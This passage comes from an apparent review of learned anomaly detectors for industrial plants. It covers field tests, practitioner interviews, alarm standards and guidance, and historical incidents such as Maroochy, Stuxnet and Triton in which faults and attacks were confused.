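EDF researchers have also tested 29 anomaly detection methods on hourly data from the Blayais nuclear plant, recorded from April 1996 to June 2021 (Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues, 2026, *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series*). The plant draws cooling water from an estuary, and leaves carried by the rivers can clog its filters and trigger an automatic reactor shutdown. The records contain 20 such events in six periods. Most methods found two obvious periods, but few found the isolated events.

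Many methods also raised the same false positives, and the researchers looked for explanations in other records. Two coincided with scheduled shutdowns of a reactor in July 2012 and July 2013, which an outage calendar would have shown immediately. The training data covered about six years and probably included other shutdowns, so a detector trained on a long recording may still raise an alarm when the operating mode changes.

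A third false positive, in March 2007, came during high river flow and a very high tide, which are ideal conditions for clogging. Parrino and colleagues suggest that staff may have intervened in time to prevent a shutdown, in which case the benchmark counted a useful warning as an error. None of the 29 methods is in operational use at EDF.

Results can also vary with the stage of operation. *Detecting Abnormal Operations in Concentrated Solar Power Plants* (2024) tests a detector on five months of thermal images from a working solar plant and separates the starting, middle and ending stages. In the first three months, average precision stayed between 0.62 and 0.91 for two of the stages but was 0.17, 0.70 and 0.19 for the other. The detector still ranked abnormal images above normal ones fairly well in that stage, so the low precision may mean only that anomalies were rare there.

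Sensor noise is a problem in the field too. *AquaFusionNet* (2025) describes a system that uses microscope images and sensor readings to find contaminated water. The system ran at seven sites for six months, and its alerts were checked against periodic laboratory tests. River intakes had more alerts and slightly more false positives than the other sites, partly because dirt built up on the sensors.

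Engineers also have to set thresholds for running equipment. *From PREVENTion to REACTion* (2025), a study of failures in naval systems, reports that a standard way of choosing the threshold gave too many false positives. But a stricter threshold could miss real failures, especially in an air compressor system. Choosing the threshold took an expert who knew how much the signals normally vary.

Blakely's sodium facility is a useful intermediate case because it has no customers but its records come from ordinary operation. Seven of Blakely's nine kinds of imitated attack could also be run on the simulated chemical process, so the results can be compared. With false alarms limited to 0.1% of normal readings, the better of two neural detectors caught between 79% and 100% of the altered readings for three disturbances on the simulator, but no more than 12% for any disturbance on the real facility.

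Older statistical methods held up much better. The best of four caught nearly all altered readings for seven of the nine disturbances on the real facility. The test period was part of the training data, so the experiment does not show how any of the detectors would handle later changes.

| Source | Site | Period | Looked for | Check on the alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues, Raman and colleagues | SWaT testbed, no customers | Live runs, length not given | Attacks | Researchers |
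| Blakely | Sodium test facility, no customers | Past recording | Imitated attacks | Known changes to the data |
| Parrino and colleagues | Nuclear plant | Past recording, 1996–2021 | Clogged filters | Plant and public records |
| *Detecting Abnormal Operations in Concentrated Solar Power Plants* | Solar plant | Five months of data | Abnormal equipment | Labels reviewed with experts |
| *AquaFusionNet* | Seven water sites | Six months live | Contaminated water | Laboratory tests |
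| Vautier and colleagues | EDF's production planning | Daily use, length not given | Abnormal forecasts | Experts, every day |

None of these cases involved a learned detector looking for attacks in the process data of a plant that serves customers while that plant's staff answered the alarms. Plants may have run such trials without publishing them. The cases therefore also lack the most direct evidence for the semantic gap, which would be a plant that gave up such a detector because of it.

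### Who supplies clean data

A detector that learns normal operation needs a recording of it. Wolsing and colleagues point out that a plant has to collect, process and verify this data. *Machine Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, a guideline for industry from the British research centre PETRAS, also requires an anomaly-free dataset for this kind of training.

A vendor can hardly do this alone, because only the plant's staff know whether a valve was sticking that week or a technician was testing a pump. Even the staff's knowledge may be incomplete. The training data that Parrino and colleagues took from the Blayais record contained two of the six periods of clogging.

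At a new production unit, EDF starts TAMIS with a general model trained on other company data, then retrains it using the experts' daily verdicts as labels. The general model loses accuracy when it is transferred. On data from thermal plants, one model's score fell by about 34%, compared with 53% for a single detector.

A control room could collect labels for faults in the same way, since operators eventually find out that a valve was stuck, but it would get very few labels for attacks. In the earlier example of a plant with 50 faults and one attack a year, ten years of careful labeling would produce 500 examples of faults and ten of attacks.

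### What official guidance asks of operators

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart published guidance on AI in plants together with agencies from five other countries. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary and covers many uses besides anomaly detection. Several of its requests apply directly to learned detectors:

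- Check first whether an established tool would meet the need.
- Test the system on separate equipment before it goes near production.
- Find out how often it is wrong, and compare its false positives with the number of real events.
- Train staff to check its output against other instruments or their own senses, and tell them what to do when the output is wrong.
- Keep a way to return to ordinary automation or manual control.

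The request about false positives applies Axelsson's point about base rates, and CISA and its partners let each plant decide how many false alarms are acceptable. In a fictional example about predicting generator failures, they require that erroneous alarms be rare and come with enough context for staff to act on them. They also recommend tools that explain a model's decisions, but consider it an open question whether these are good enough for industrial plants.

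NIST's guidance for manufacturers also leaves interpreting alarms to the plant. According to McCarthy and colleagues' summary, even manufacturers in the lowest of three categories should review detected events to understand the attackers' targets and methods, and should combine data from several sources, such as network monitoring, physical access records and user reports. These sources could help distinguish an attack from a fault, but using them takes staff time.

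PETRAS recommends tools that show operators where, when and why the detector classified data as anomalous, but operators may still not know what caused the anomaly.

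## What operators and security staff say

In a 2025 study, Fung and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners who work on protecting industrial control systems to learn why few plants use AI-based detectors, even though these can find attacks. The interviews were semi-structured, with topics prepared in advance and room for follow-up questions. A 2024 poster on the same project by Fung, Zeng and Bauer, *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, lists engineers, vendors and consultants among the participants.

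### Three tasks around an alarm

From the interviews, Fung and colleagues derived a common workflow:

1. Before an incident, staff set up the system that raises alarms.
2. During an incident, they diagnose the alarm and coordinate the operators' response.
3. Afterwards, they analyse the recorded data and improve the alarm rules.

Most published detectors help only with the first task. Practitioners often struggled with the others, especially diagnosis, and Fung and colleagues propose that researchers design AI tools for those tasks instead. A tool for the third task might search a year of records for a limit that one level meter's readings cross forty times a day without anyone acting on it.

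This finding supports the semantic gap argument only indirectly, because the practitioners were describing their current alarms, and engineers set most of the limits for those alarms by hand. If diagnosis is already the harder part, a learned detector that only adds alarms gives staff more of the work they find difficult.

Fung and colleagues mostly name barriers other than unclear alarms. They mention limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology, and the poster adds technical capability and regulatory requirements. A plant that does not record its process data cannot train a detector, however clear the alarms would be.

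Trust is more closely connected with the semantic gap. Fung and colleagues recommend interactive pilot projects in which vendors show how a model works. In a pilot, engineers could replay data from last month's filter cleaning and pump changeover to see which the detector flags and why. They would also learn how many needless alarms to expect and whether the plant records enough data.

### The alarms that operators already have

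An older study, *Alarm information in fault diagnosis*, used interviews, questionnaires and observation to find out how operators handle alarms. It distinguishes six stages: observe, accept, analyse, investigate, correct and monitor. Each stage needs different information, and information that helps at one stage may hinder another. An anomaly detector helps operators observe that something is wrong, but the semantic gap appears when they try to analyse and investigate it.

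Diagnosis can fail with ordinary alarms too. Chemical Engineering Progress (2017) cites a study of 11 incidents in which a vessel overflowed. Operators most often failed because they did not notice the problem or identified the wrong cause. Knowing what to do but turning the wrong valve was much less common. Because operators often missed the problem, better detection would also have had some value.

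Operators may fail to notice a problem because they have too many alarms. According to *Process Alarm Management*, a typical offshore installation may have between 40,000 and 150,000 configured alarms. *Advanced Methods for Alarm Monitoring and Alarm Flood Analysis* (Zhou, 2021) attributes the growth in alarms to computerised control systems, which make alarms easy to add, and to companies that never properly review the ones they have.

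Nuisance alarms require no action from the operator. A level hovering around its limit, for example, can set off the same alarm repeatedly. In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them. ISA-18.2, the US standard for alarm systems in the process industries, gives the example of more than ten alarms in ten minutes.

In *When Alarms Stop Warning and Start Failing* (Chemical Processing), an engineer describes a plant upset that set off 30 to 70 alarms a minute, leaving the operator about one to two seconds for each. The engineer also helped improve the alarm system at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant after its 1979 accident. The damaged unit had more than twice as many alarms as its sister unit, and some were behind the main panel, where operators could not see them.

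Matthew Hawkridge of the vendor Ovarro writes in UNITRACC's *Harnessing Data to Meet Alarm System Standard* (2022) that UK water utilities also receive many alarms, 40,000 to 60,000 a quarter. If that figure is for one utility, it is 440 to 660 a day. The article also gives a figure of thousands a day, so the numbers are rough, and Ovarro, as a vendor, has reason to stress the problem.

A learned detector would add little to this load if it kept to Blakely's budget of about three false alarms a day, which is less than 1% of 440. The detector in the earlier calculation, with 86 false alarms a day, would add between 13% and 20%. The burden also depends on how long each alarm takes to handle. An operator may need a few seconds for a familiar alarm, while three unfamiliar ones at ten minutes each take half an hour.

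### Every alarm needs a response

ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal that tells the operator about a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition requiring a timely response, so a signal that requires no response should not be an alarm. *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), a report from IOGP, the association of oil and gas producers, likewise describes alarms as alerts to situations that require action. EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, also wants operators to be able to quickly judge an alarm's source and importance.

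Plants apply this rule through alarm rationalisation, which Processing Magazine's *From alarm floods to actionable alerts* recommends as the remedy for alarm floods. Engineers review each alarm and write down its purpose. If nobody can name a response to an alarm, they remove it or turn it into a message that the operator can read later.

The table below does this for the example tank, which overflows at 1,200 mm, and then for an alarm from a neural detector covering the whole plant. The entries and the detector's numbers are illustrative.

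| Entry | High-level alarm at 850 mm | Anomaly score of 0.50, threshold 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely causes | Inlet valve open too long, faulty level meter | Anything that affects one of 51 sensors and actuators |
| Consequence if ignored | Tank overflows | Unknown |
| Response | Compare with the flow meters, then shut the inflow by hand or disregard the reading | None that an engineer could write in advance |
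| Time available | About 17 minutes if the level is rising at 21 mm a minute | Unknown |

The anomaly score would fail this review. An engineer could write "investigate the plant" in the third row, but that would not tell the operator where to begin, and the last row would still be empty.

The high-level alarm meets the alarm standard without identifying its cause, because the operator's first step is the same for a jammed valve and an attack. A detector could therefore meet the standard without distinguishing faults from attacks, provided its alarms indicated a particular danger and a first step. This favours detectors that monitor one device at a time, such as MinMax.

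A plant could also send the detector's results to an engineer or a security analyst instead of the control room, much as TAMIS sends EDF's experts a daily report. The rule about operator alarms would then not apply, but somebody would still need time to read the results.

### Signs of an attack that security staff look for

Asiri and colleagues asked security professionals which indicators of compromise they considered useful in industrial systems. In their first survey, 32 people, about a quarter of them academic researchers, received descriptions of four attacks and ticked the relevant indicators on a list.

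| Attack | Sign that most participants chose | Participants (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Unusual outbound network traffic | 28 |
| Attack on the Ukrainian power grid | Unusual use of remote-access (VPN) connections | 28 |
| Overloading a system with traffic | Unexpected use of resources, unusual response sizes | 30 each |
| Altering messages between two devices | Inconsistent packet contents | 21 |

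Agreement was lowest for the last attack, which is also the closest to a falsified level reading. An alarm about unusual data points was the second most common choice for that attack, with 19 votes.

The survey measured which signs people consider relevant, and judging relevance is easier than recognising the signs in a working plant. Participants knew that an attack had taken place, and two of the four cases are famous. Asiri and colleagues also restricted the list to signs known from office networks and left physical ones, such as odd pressures or temperatures, for later work. Their results therefore do not show whether staff could recognise an attack in process data.

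Asked what hinders the identification of attacks, 30 of the 32 participants chose the inability to distinguish legitimate activity from malicious behaviour, 27 chose insufficient knowledge of how the systems work, and 24 chose not knowing where to find the evidence. The first answer covers more than telling a fault from an attack, since it would also apply to a technician's laptop that looks like an intruder's. Still, it describes a problem with interpretation, so it bears directly on the semantic gap. A better detector would not supply the knowledge that most participants also said was lacking.

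### Missing records

Participants also rated sources of evidence by value, collection effort and volatility (how quickly the data is lost if nobody saves it).

| Source | High value | High effort | High volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Data from computers on the network | 94% | 6% | 3% |
| Intrusion detection and firewall logs | 84% | 3% | 3% |
| Field devices such as PLCs | 16% | 75% | 97% |

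Security staff value network traffic most as evidence, and they find data from the devices closest to the process the hardest to get. This may help explain why commercial products begin with network traffic. A plant may have years of level readings in its historian but no record of who changed a controller's settings.

Participants in the second survey, of 20 industrial security specialists, gave some of the reasons. One said that the devices at the lowest levels keep no useful security logs, since they do not record, for example, the address a command came from. Another complained that the plant is not allowed to log in to a supplier's equipment, or to install security tools on it without the supplier's approval. A third reported that busy network switches drop some of the packets copied for monitoring.

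Missing records affect the earlier calculation with 50 faults and one attack a year. In that calculation, a suspicious network record appeared in 50% of attacks and 0.5% of faults. Suppose monitoring loses half of these records at random.

1. The record now appears in 25% of attacks and 0.25% of faults. The likelihood ratio is still 100, so a record that does appear is as informative as before.
2. An operator who calls the analyst only when there is a record now misses 75% of attacks, up from 50%.
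3. The absence of a record says less. It lowers the odds of an attack only to about 1:66, compared with 1:100 before.

### Who answers the alarm

Control-room operators and security analysts may both read an alarm, and plants divide the work between them in different ways. Gnanasekaran, Nilsen and Heegaard interviewed 14 people, most of them in Norwegian industry, for *A Comparative Study of Security Operations Center Models for Operational Technology*. Six worked for industrial companies, six for firms that sell security monitoring services, and two elsewhere.

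| Who monitors the plant | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One team for office and plant | Can follow an attack from the office into the plant, costs less | Staff drift towards office incidents and lose knowledge of the plant |
| A separate team for the plant | Knows the process, keeps working if the office network fails | May miss how an attack arrived, costs more |
| A monitoring service | Affordable cover around the clock | Generic detection rules and little knowledge of the site |
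| The supplier of the control system | Knows the equipment well | Monitors only its own system |

The way a company organises its work can create a semantic gap. A consultant from a monitoring service warned that analysts who are not in close contact with the customer treat plant alerts like office ones. An interviewee from an industrial company said that, without context, even an ordinary login can cause a needless alarm. A phone call can settle an alarm about an unknown laptop only if the analyst knows whom to call.

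Gnanasekaran and colleagues also rated how well organisations had developed various abilities, though they call these ratings subjective. Learned baselines of normal traffic were common, but few organisations combined them with information such as maintenance schedules and shifts. Most still only aspired to have a security team monitor the physical process.

Legal requirements may make the problem worse for smaller companies. One interviewee expected the European NIS2 directive to lead more Norwegian companies to buy monitoring from a service provider. They would then comply with the law, but their alarms would go to people outside the plant.

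Asiri and colleagues heard similar complaints in their second survey. An analyst may take a changed pump setting for a routine adjustment, while a control engineer would see that it makes no sense. The engineer may notice an odd reading but not realise that an operator's screen should never connect to an outside address. One participant said that security staff and teams in the field "don't exchange enough". Another said that people hesitate to report something suspicious if it might slow production.

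Zanutto, Shreeve and colleagues, who also interviewed people in the field, describe security workers who have to satisfy managers, control engineers, office IT staff and site operators at once. Some plants have no dedicated security staff. *Cybersecurity Practices in Industrial Automation and Control Systems* (2026), a study of Croatian firms that install control systems, cites interviews in which professionals said that employers often add security tasks to existing jobs without adequate training. In such a plant, an overworked operator may also have to act as the security analyst.

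### What a usable alert would contain

In *Exploiting user-centred design to secure industrial control systems* (2024), Nunes, Kayan and colleagues set out to make a security tool that plants would be more likely to deploy. They had planned a new way of displaying network traffic, but three experts from three industrial security companies persuaded them otherwise.

In a first session of just over two hours, the experts explained that most people in a plant cannot interpret network traffic. Safety engineers, for example, tend not to look at intrusion alerts, which arrive separately from safety alerts. The experts asked for a system that links three things: the network traffic, the data from the controllers and the cost to the business. It should offer a different view to each kind of user:

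- An engineer would see which part of the process the affected device controls and how an attack could affect safety. An IP address alone rarely helps.
- A network administrator or security analyst would see the traffic that caused the alarm.
- A director would see how much money the company could lose.

They also wanted each alert to show how confident the system is and how it arrived at that figure. They insisted that people make the final decision, because shutting down part of a plant can itself be dangerous.

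The researchers drew mock-ups of such a system, and the same experts liked them in a second session. Nobody used the system in a plant, so the study shows what three specialists want but not that it would work. The experts advised getting feedback on the technical displays from more people who routinely run a plant.

A confidence figure could also mislead. In the mock-up it comes from the classifier that detects the attack. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of faults and attacks reports 90% confidence that an alarm is an attack. Because the training odds were 1:1, 90% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. In a plant with 50 faults for each attack, the same evidence gives odds of 9:50, or a probability of about 15%. An operator who trusted the 90% would expect an attack about six times as often as one occurred. The figure becomes useful only after someone adjusts it to the plant's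 own history, and most plants have no recorded attacks to use for that.

The experts also said that the operations team usually hears of a problem first, followed by specialised engineers, then the security analysts and eventually the board. Deciding on a response takes hours, they said, even for an imminent safety problem. The tank operator, who has 17 minutes, must act long before the analyst joins in.

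### How much weight the interviews can bear

People in this field are hard to recruit for research. Asiri and colleagues invited ten experts to interviews or group discussions, and all ten declined, mainly because of company privacy rules, fear of revealing weaknesses and data protection law. The researchers then switched to anonymous online surveys, but 44 of the 76 people invited to the first and 35 of the 55 invited to the second did not take part. Those who answered may differ from those who did not, for example by working for more open companies. Lamberts and colleagues say operators' secrecy is part of the reason so little research covers what happens after an intrusion alert.

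The samples also include few people who answer process alarms. Asiri, Nunes and Gnanasekaran list no control-room operators among their participants. Most participants were security specialists, who naturally notice problems with security alerts. Operators might have complained first about the number of alarms on their screens or about having no time for another system.

Interviews are better evidence that a problem exists than of how often it stops a deployment. People can report what makes their work difficult, but they may not know why their company decided not to buy a detector, for example if the decision depended on a budget meeting they didn't attend. A vendor and a customer may also each sincerely blame the other, citing the customer's poor data or the vendor's sales talk.

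AI was also a minor subject in some of these conversations. Of the 1,141 codes that Gnanasekaran and colleagues assigned to themes in their transcripts, 21 concerned AI and 150 concerned the difficulty of giving analysts context about the plant. The numbers partly reflect the questions, which were about how to organise monitoring. Four interviewees were optimistic about AI as an aid, for example to filter alarms or to find an attacker who shows up only every few months. One security manager said it would be a problem if analysts could not explain what the AI had found, and worried that a model trained on confidential data might reveal that data.

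The closest thing to a failed deployment in the studies by Asiri, Nunes and Gnanasekaran is an attempt at dedicated plant monitoring, recalled by a security engineer at an industrial company. The engineer said it came to nothing because the monitoring team had no real responsibility for it. Clearer alarms would probably not have helped, since nobody had the time or authority to act on them.

The interviews therefore support the view that the semantic gap is a real barrier, but not that it is the main one. Fung and colleagues found that diagnosis is hard and that data and trust are lacking, but they did not measure which problem matters most. A plant needs data, money and enough trust in a detector before it can buy and install one, while the difficulty of interpreting alarms appears only once the detector is in use. If few plants get that far, few practitioners can report this difficulty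 from experience, even if it would stop many deployments later.

For some small companies, the semantic gap is also partly a result of the budget. One interviewee in Norway said that their company was too small to keep a separate security team for the plant. Such a company can share a team with the office or buy a monitoring service, but either way its alarms go to people who know less about the process than a dedicated plant team would.

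## Incidents in which faults and attacks were confused

Incident reports show how people decided whether a problem was a fault or an attack, how long a wrong answer lasted and what corrected it. Five incidents have public records detailed enough to trace this. In three of them, people first mistook an attack for a fault. In the other two, officials suspected an attack that probably never happened.

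### The Maroochy sewage spills

Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, had 142 sewage pumping stations that communicated with a central computer by radio. A contractor, Hunter Watertech, had just installed the control system. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the system never had more than three or four faults a day until late January 2000. Then pumps stopped responding and stations lost contact with the central computer. Some alarms were false, and others never arrived.

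The council suspected the new system. Abrams and Weiss report in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* that Robert Stringfellow, the engineer in charge of the council's water and sewage services, later said it was easier at first to blame installation errors. The contractor reinstalled the software and checked everything, but the settings at the pumping stations kept changing in ways the system could not have caused by itself.

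The system kept no log, so nobody could see where the changes came from. In early February the contractor began recording every message on the radio network. The disruptive messages seemed to come from pumping station 14, but an engineer who went there found it working properly, with no sign of tampering. He gave the station a new number, so that any further message from "station 14" had to be false. He caught such messages on 16 March, and the contractor concluded, after nearly two months of misdiagnosis, that a person was causing the faults.

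The right diagnosis did not stop the attack. The contractor still didn't know who the intruder was, and the council had to send workers out to run pumps by hand. Ten days later about 800,000 litres of raw sewage overflowed. On 23 April police stopped the car of Vitek Boden, who had been the contractor's site supervisor until December. They found a laptop, a radio and a pumping-station controller with the same station number as that evening's false messages. The laptop's startup and shutdown times also matched the intrusions in the contractor's log.

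In court, Boden argued that malfunctions or employee mistakes could have produced some of the messages. He pointed to three identical messages sent on one day from three different station numbers. Two engineers testified that maintenance staff had sent two of the three while trying to repair the damage. The repair work had therefore left traces much like those of the attack.

The jury found Boden guilty, and the judge sentenced him to two years in prison. His appeal succeeded in part, according to the court index of Queensland Judgments, although Abrams and Weiss write that it failed. In May 2002 the Court of Appeal set aside six of the 26 convictions for using a computer without consent to cause harm. The court considered, among other questions, whether the evidence could support the verdicts. It is well established that Boden carried out the attack, but not that he caused every malfunction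 prosecutors attributed to him.

The start and end of the attack are also unclear. Idaho National Laboratory dates the first intrusions to late January, but the charges covered the period from 9 February, so some of the January faults may have been ordinary trouble with a new system. The number of faults did not return to normal until October, about six months after the last intrusion.

The diagnosis mattered legally too. Computerwoche's *Utility hack led to security overhaul* reports that, because the environmental regulator was trying to prosecute the utility, the utility told the authorities it suspected an attack.

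### Stuxnet's broken centrifuges

Operators at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, saw centrifuges fail, but they had seen this before because the plant used an old and unreliable model. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) cites officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency who put the ordinary failure rate at up to 10% a year. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reports that a protection system isolated failing centrifuges and that the control-room screen showed each one as a grey dot. A press photograph that Iran published in 2008 shows a screen with two grey dots.

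One version of Stuxnet raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges and a later one changed their speed. The displays showed normal values during both attacks. The journalist Kim Zetter, who wrote a book on Stuxnet, says the later version did this by replaying earlier readings, as the first had, but Langner says it left the last normal values in place, which was enough because the speed of a healthy centrifuge hardly changes.

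Zetter testified in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Fully Operational* (2026) that the engineers knew they had a problem but could not find its cause, and that the malware remained undetected for three years. The reporter David Sanger says in GBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012) that Iran fired people and took centrifuges out of service while it looked for the cause. The attackers had counted on this confusion. The Iran Times, citing Sanger's book, quotes one of them as expecting the Iranians to blame "bad parts, or bad engineering, or just incompetence".

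Researchers found Stuxnet in 2010 on computers outside the plant, where it had spread, and worked out what it did from its code rather than from the plant's readings. The code did not show how many centrifuges the malware had broken.

Albright and colleagues estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, when it had installed at most 8,692. At the usual failure rate of 10% a year, about 220 would have broken in three months. Losing 1,000 in about three months would be four to five times that rate, which is suspicious, but a bad batch of centrifuges could also have caused it. Albright and colleagues found this explanation unusual though not impossible, in particular because it did not explain why the centrifuges had lasted so long before failing. Langner also conceded that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had a different cause.

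### The first Triton shutdown

Many hazardous plants have a safety system, a separate set of controllers that shuts the process down when conditions become dangerous. In June 2017 the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia caused a shutdown. The system's manufacturer, Schneider Electric, attributed the shutdown to a mechanical failure, according to Julian Gutmanis, who later worked on the case (Dark Reading, *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known*).

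The plant shut down again on 4 August. This time, according to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), an internal investigation found malware, now called Triton, that was meant to disable the safety system. The controllers had shut the plant down, as designed, after a check on their own code failed. Zetter told the House Committee on Homeland Security that a flaw in the malware had triggered the shutdowns.

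The mistake therefore lasted five to nine weeks, depending on the date in June. CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) quotes Gutmanis as saying that the June investigation was too limited in scope and missed a chance to find the attackers. The August attack is well documented, but the public account of the June diagnosis rests largely on Gutmanis, who joined the second investigation but not the first.

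The first diagnosis was understandable, because a safety controller that unexpectedly shuts down a plant looks faulty. Finding another cause required inspecting the controller's program, and there seemed to be little reason to do that after a diagnosis of mechanical failure.

### The water pump in Illinois

In November 2011 a pump failed at the Curran-Gardner water district near Springfield, Illinois. The control system had been switching on and off. A repairman found a connection in the logs from a Russian address under the name Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system. The district told a state agency, and on 10 November the state's terrorism and intelligence centre issued a note titled "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion".

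Krebs on Security (2011) reported that Joe Weiss, coauthor of the Maroochy case study, had summarised the note on his blog. The Christian Science Monitor's *Cyberattack on Illinois water utility may confirm Stuxnet warnings* described the incident as possibly the first successful attempt to destroy a piece of critical US infrastructure.

On 23 November ICS-CERT, the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems, contradicted the state centre's note, correcting an error that had lasted 13 days. ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011) states that the team and the FBI interviewed staff, inspected the equipment and analysed the logs, and found no evidence of an intrusion. The cause of the pump failure was still undetermined.

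Mimlitz explained to the Associated Press (2011) that he had been on holiday in Russia in June when someone from the water district phoned and asked him to check some data. He logged on and did so without mentioning where he was. The connection from Russia and the pump failure were both real, but they happened five months apart. He said a simple phone call would have cleared the matter up immediately.

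The repairman's mistake is easy to make, because the further back someone searches, the more likely they are to find something odd. Suppose, for illustration, that a harmless but strange-looking login happens at random twice a year on average. The chance of finding at least one is about 1 in 4,400 in the hour before a pump failure and about 57% in the five months before it. Finding one in the longer search therefore hardly changes the odds that the pump failure was an attack.

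### The chemical setting in Oldsmar

On 5 February 2021, an operator at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for sodium hydroxide rise to a dangerous level. The plant adds small doses of this caustic chemical to its water. The operator corrected the setting, and officials announced that an intruder had changed it. Idaho National Laboratory (2025) also treats the event as an attack. It adds that the plant had alarms for dangerous chemical levels and that officials expected the change to take 24 to 36 hours to affect the water supply.

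That account came into doubt in 2023, when Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's former city manager, said that the FBI had found no sign of outside access and that an employee had probably caused the change by mistake. The FBI said that it had not been able to confirm a targeted intrusion, which does not rule one out. The incident can fairly be described as an unconfirmed attack that was probably an error.

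The first explanation of the Oldsmar incident has been harder to correct than that of the Illinois incident. Zetter still described the Oldsmar plant as hacked at the July 2025 hearing. One reason may be that the Illinois team published its conclusion and the kinds of evidence behind it, while the public learned of the doubts about Oldsmar from a former official's remarks and a short FBI statement.

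### False displays in 2026

More recent intrusions could have caused the same confusion. CISA and other US agencies have been tracking a group that they believe is linked to Iran. The group has interfered with PLCs in government facilities, water systems and the energy sector since at least March 2026. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, the FBI found that the intruders had copied project files from the controllers and manipulated the data on operators' screens.

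A false display can lead an operator to cause damage without further action by the attacker. If the screen wrongly showed the example tank close to overflowing, an operator who believed it would shut the inlet by hand, and the tank would run dry, as it does when a PLC acts on a false reading. An operator who doubts the figure may still suspect a bad meter or a software error before an attack. The article describes no case in which staff made this mistake, so the intrusions show that it could happen but not how often it does.

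Other attacks are much harder to mistake for a fault. At an Israeli food producer, liquid carbon dioxide flooded and destroyed the compressors of a refrigeration system, and engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system. The flooding alone might have passed for a stuck valve. But the intruder had also changed the controller's login details and locked the operators out, which a mechanical fault would not cause.

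The same article covers fast16, a sabotage program that the security research group SentinelLabs uncovered. Its core components date from 2005. The program altered the results of engineering simulations and gave engineers no sign of this. An engineer whose simulation disagreed with a physical test would probably have suspected the model or their own input.

Such cases are a small part of the total. The security company Kaspersky listed about forty incidents for the second quarter of 2026, and only a handful reached the machinery. Most were break-ins to office systems, data theft or ransomware, which do not look like process faults.

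### What a detector might have added

None of the five plants seems to have had a learned anomaly detector running on process data, so the table gives a best guess at what one would have added.

| Incident | What people already knew | What a detector could have added | What it could not have supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy | Faults had increased sharply | Little | Who was sending the messages |
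| Stuxnet | Centrifuges were breaking | Little, unless it had separate sensors | The malicious code |
| Triton, June 2017 | The safety system had shut the plant down | Evidence that the process had been normal beforehand | The program inside the safety controllers |
| Illinois | A pump had failed | Possibly an earlier warning about the pump | Who had logged in, and why |
| Oldsmar | The chemical setting was wrong | An alarm within seconds | Who had changed the setting |

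In each case somebody had already noticed that something was wrong, so detection was not the main difficulty. The evidence that settled the first four cases came from outside the process data and was, respectively, a radio log and a seized laptop, the malware's code, the contents of a safety system, and interviews combined with access logs. Oldsmar remains in doubt because investigators did not find such evidence.

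A detector at Maroochy would also have lacked sound training data, because the control system was new and a recording of its first weeks would have included installation faults. Idaho National Laboratory lists other clues that staff might have noticed early on, such as missing equipment at the contractor and an unfamiliar vehicle near the pumping stations, neither of which the sewage system's sensors measured.

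Stuxnet would have defeated most detectors that rely on the controllers' own data. The detectors in Blakely's tests, for example, missed nearly all replayed readings. A program that looked for exact repetition might have done better, because the first version of Stuxnet looped the same 21 seconds of readings, and real measurements are never quite that regular. Independent sensors would have been more reliable. Langner points out that staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard the machines slow down and speed up if they had taken off their ear protectors. A microphone connected to a separate recorder could have picked up the same change, but the engineers would still have had to decide whether the drives were failing or somebody was interfering with them.

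A detector could have made matters worse after the first Triton shutdown. If a flaw in the malware triggered the shutdown, temperatures and pressures were probably normal until the plant stopped, so the detector would probably have raised no alarm. Investigators could reasonably have taken the lack of an alarm as further evidence that a part of the safety system had broken.

Process data might have helped more in the Illinois case than in the others, though as a record to consult and not as a source of alarms. An engineer could have compared the pump's behaviour before and after the June login. If nothing had changed for months, the login was unlikely to have harmed the pump. A detector on network traffic could have helped even more by raising an alarm on the day of the Russian connection, when whoever had just phoned Mimlitz could have explained it.

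At Oldsmar, a simple limit on the chemical setting would have raised an alarm, and the plant already had alarms for dangerous chemical levels. This alarm would have been the same for an intruder and for an employee who had pressed the wrong keys. It would also have led to the same first step, which the operator took without it.

### Why these cases cannot give an error rate

These cases became known because they were unusual. A technician who replaces a worn bearing records the work in a maintenance log, not a public report. If a thousand plants each had 50 faults a year, as in the earlier example, hardly any of those 50,000 faults would appear in the literature. Five incidents over two decades therefore show that people sometimes confuse faults with attacks and that the mistake can last from days to years, but they do not show how often this happens.

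Even a serious accident can get little attention in this debate if everyone agrees on its cause. In 2009 a metro train in Washington, DC, ran into another because track sensors had failed, killing nine people and injuring 80. Zetter told the House Committee on Homeland Security that, as far as anyone knows, it was not an attack. She mentioned it because a known weakness in train brakes could let an attacker cause a similar collision.

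Attacks that staff still mistake for faults are missing from the record. The three attacks described here came to light partly because the attackers gave themselves away. Boden continued after the contractor began logging the radio traffic, Stuxnet spread far beyond its target, and Triton shut down the plant it was supposed to leave running. More careful attackers might never have been found, so a list of known cases probably makes misdiagnosed attacks look easier to uncover than they are.

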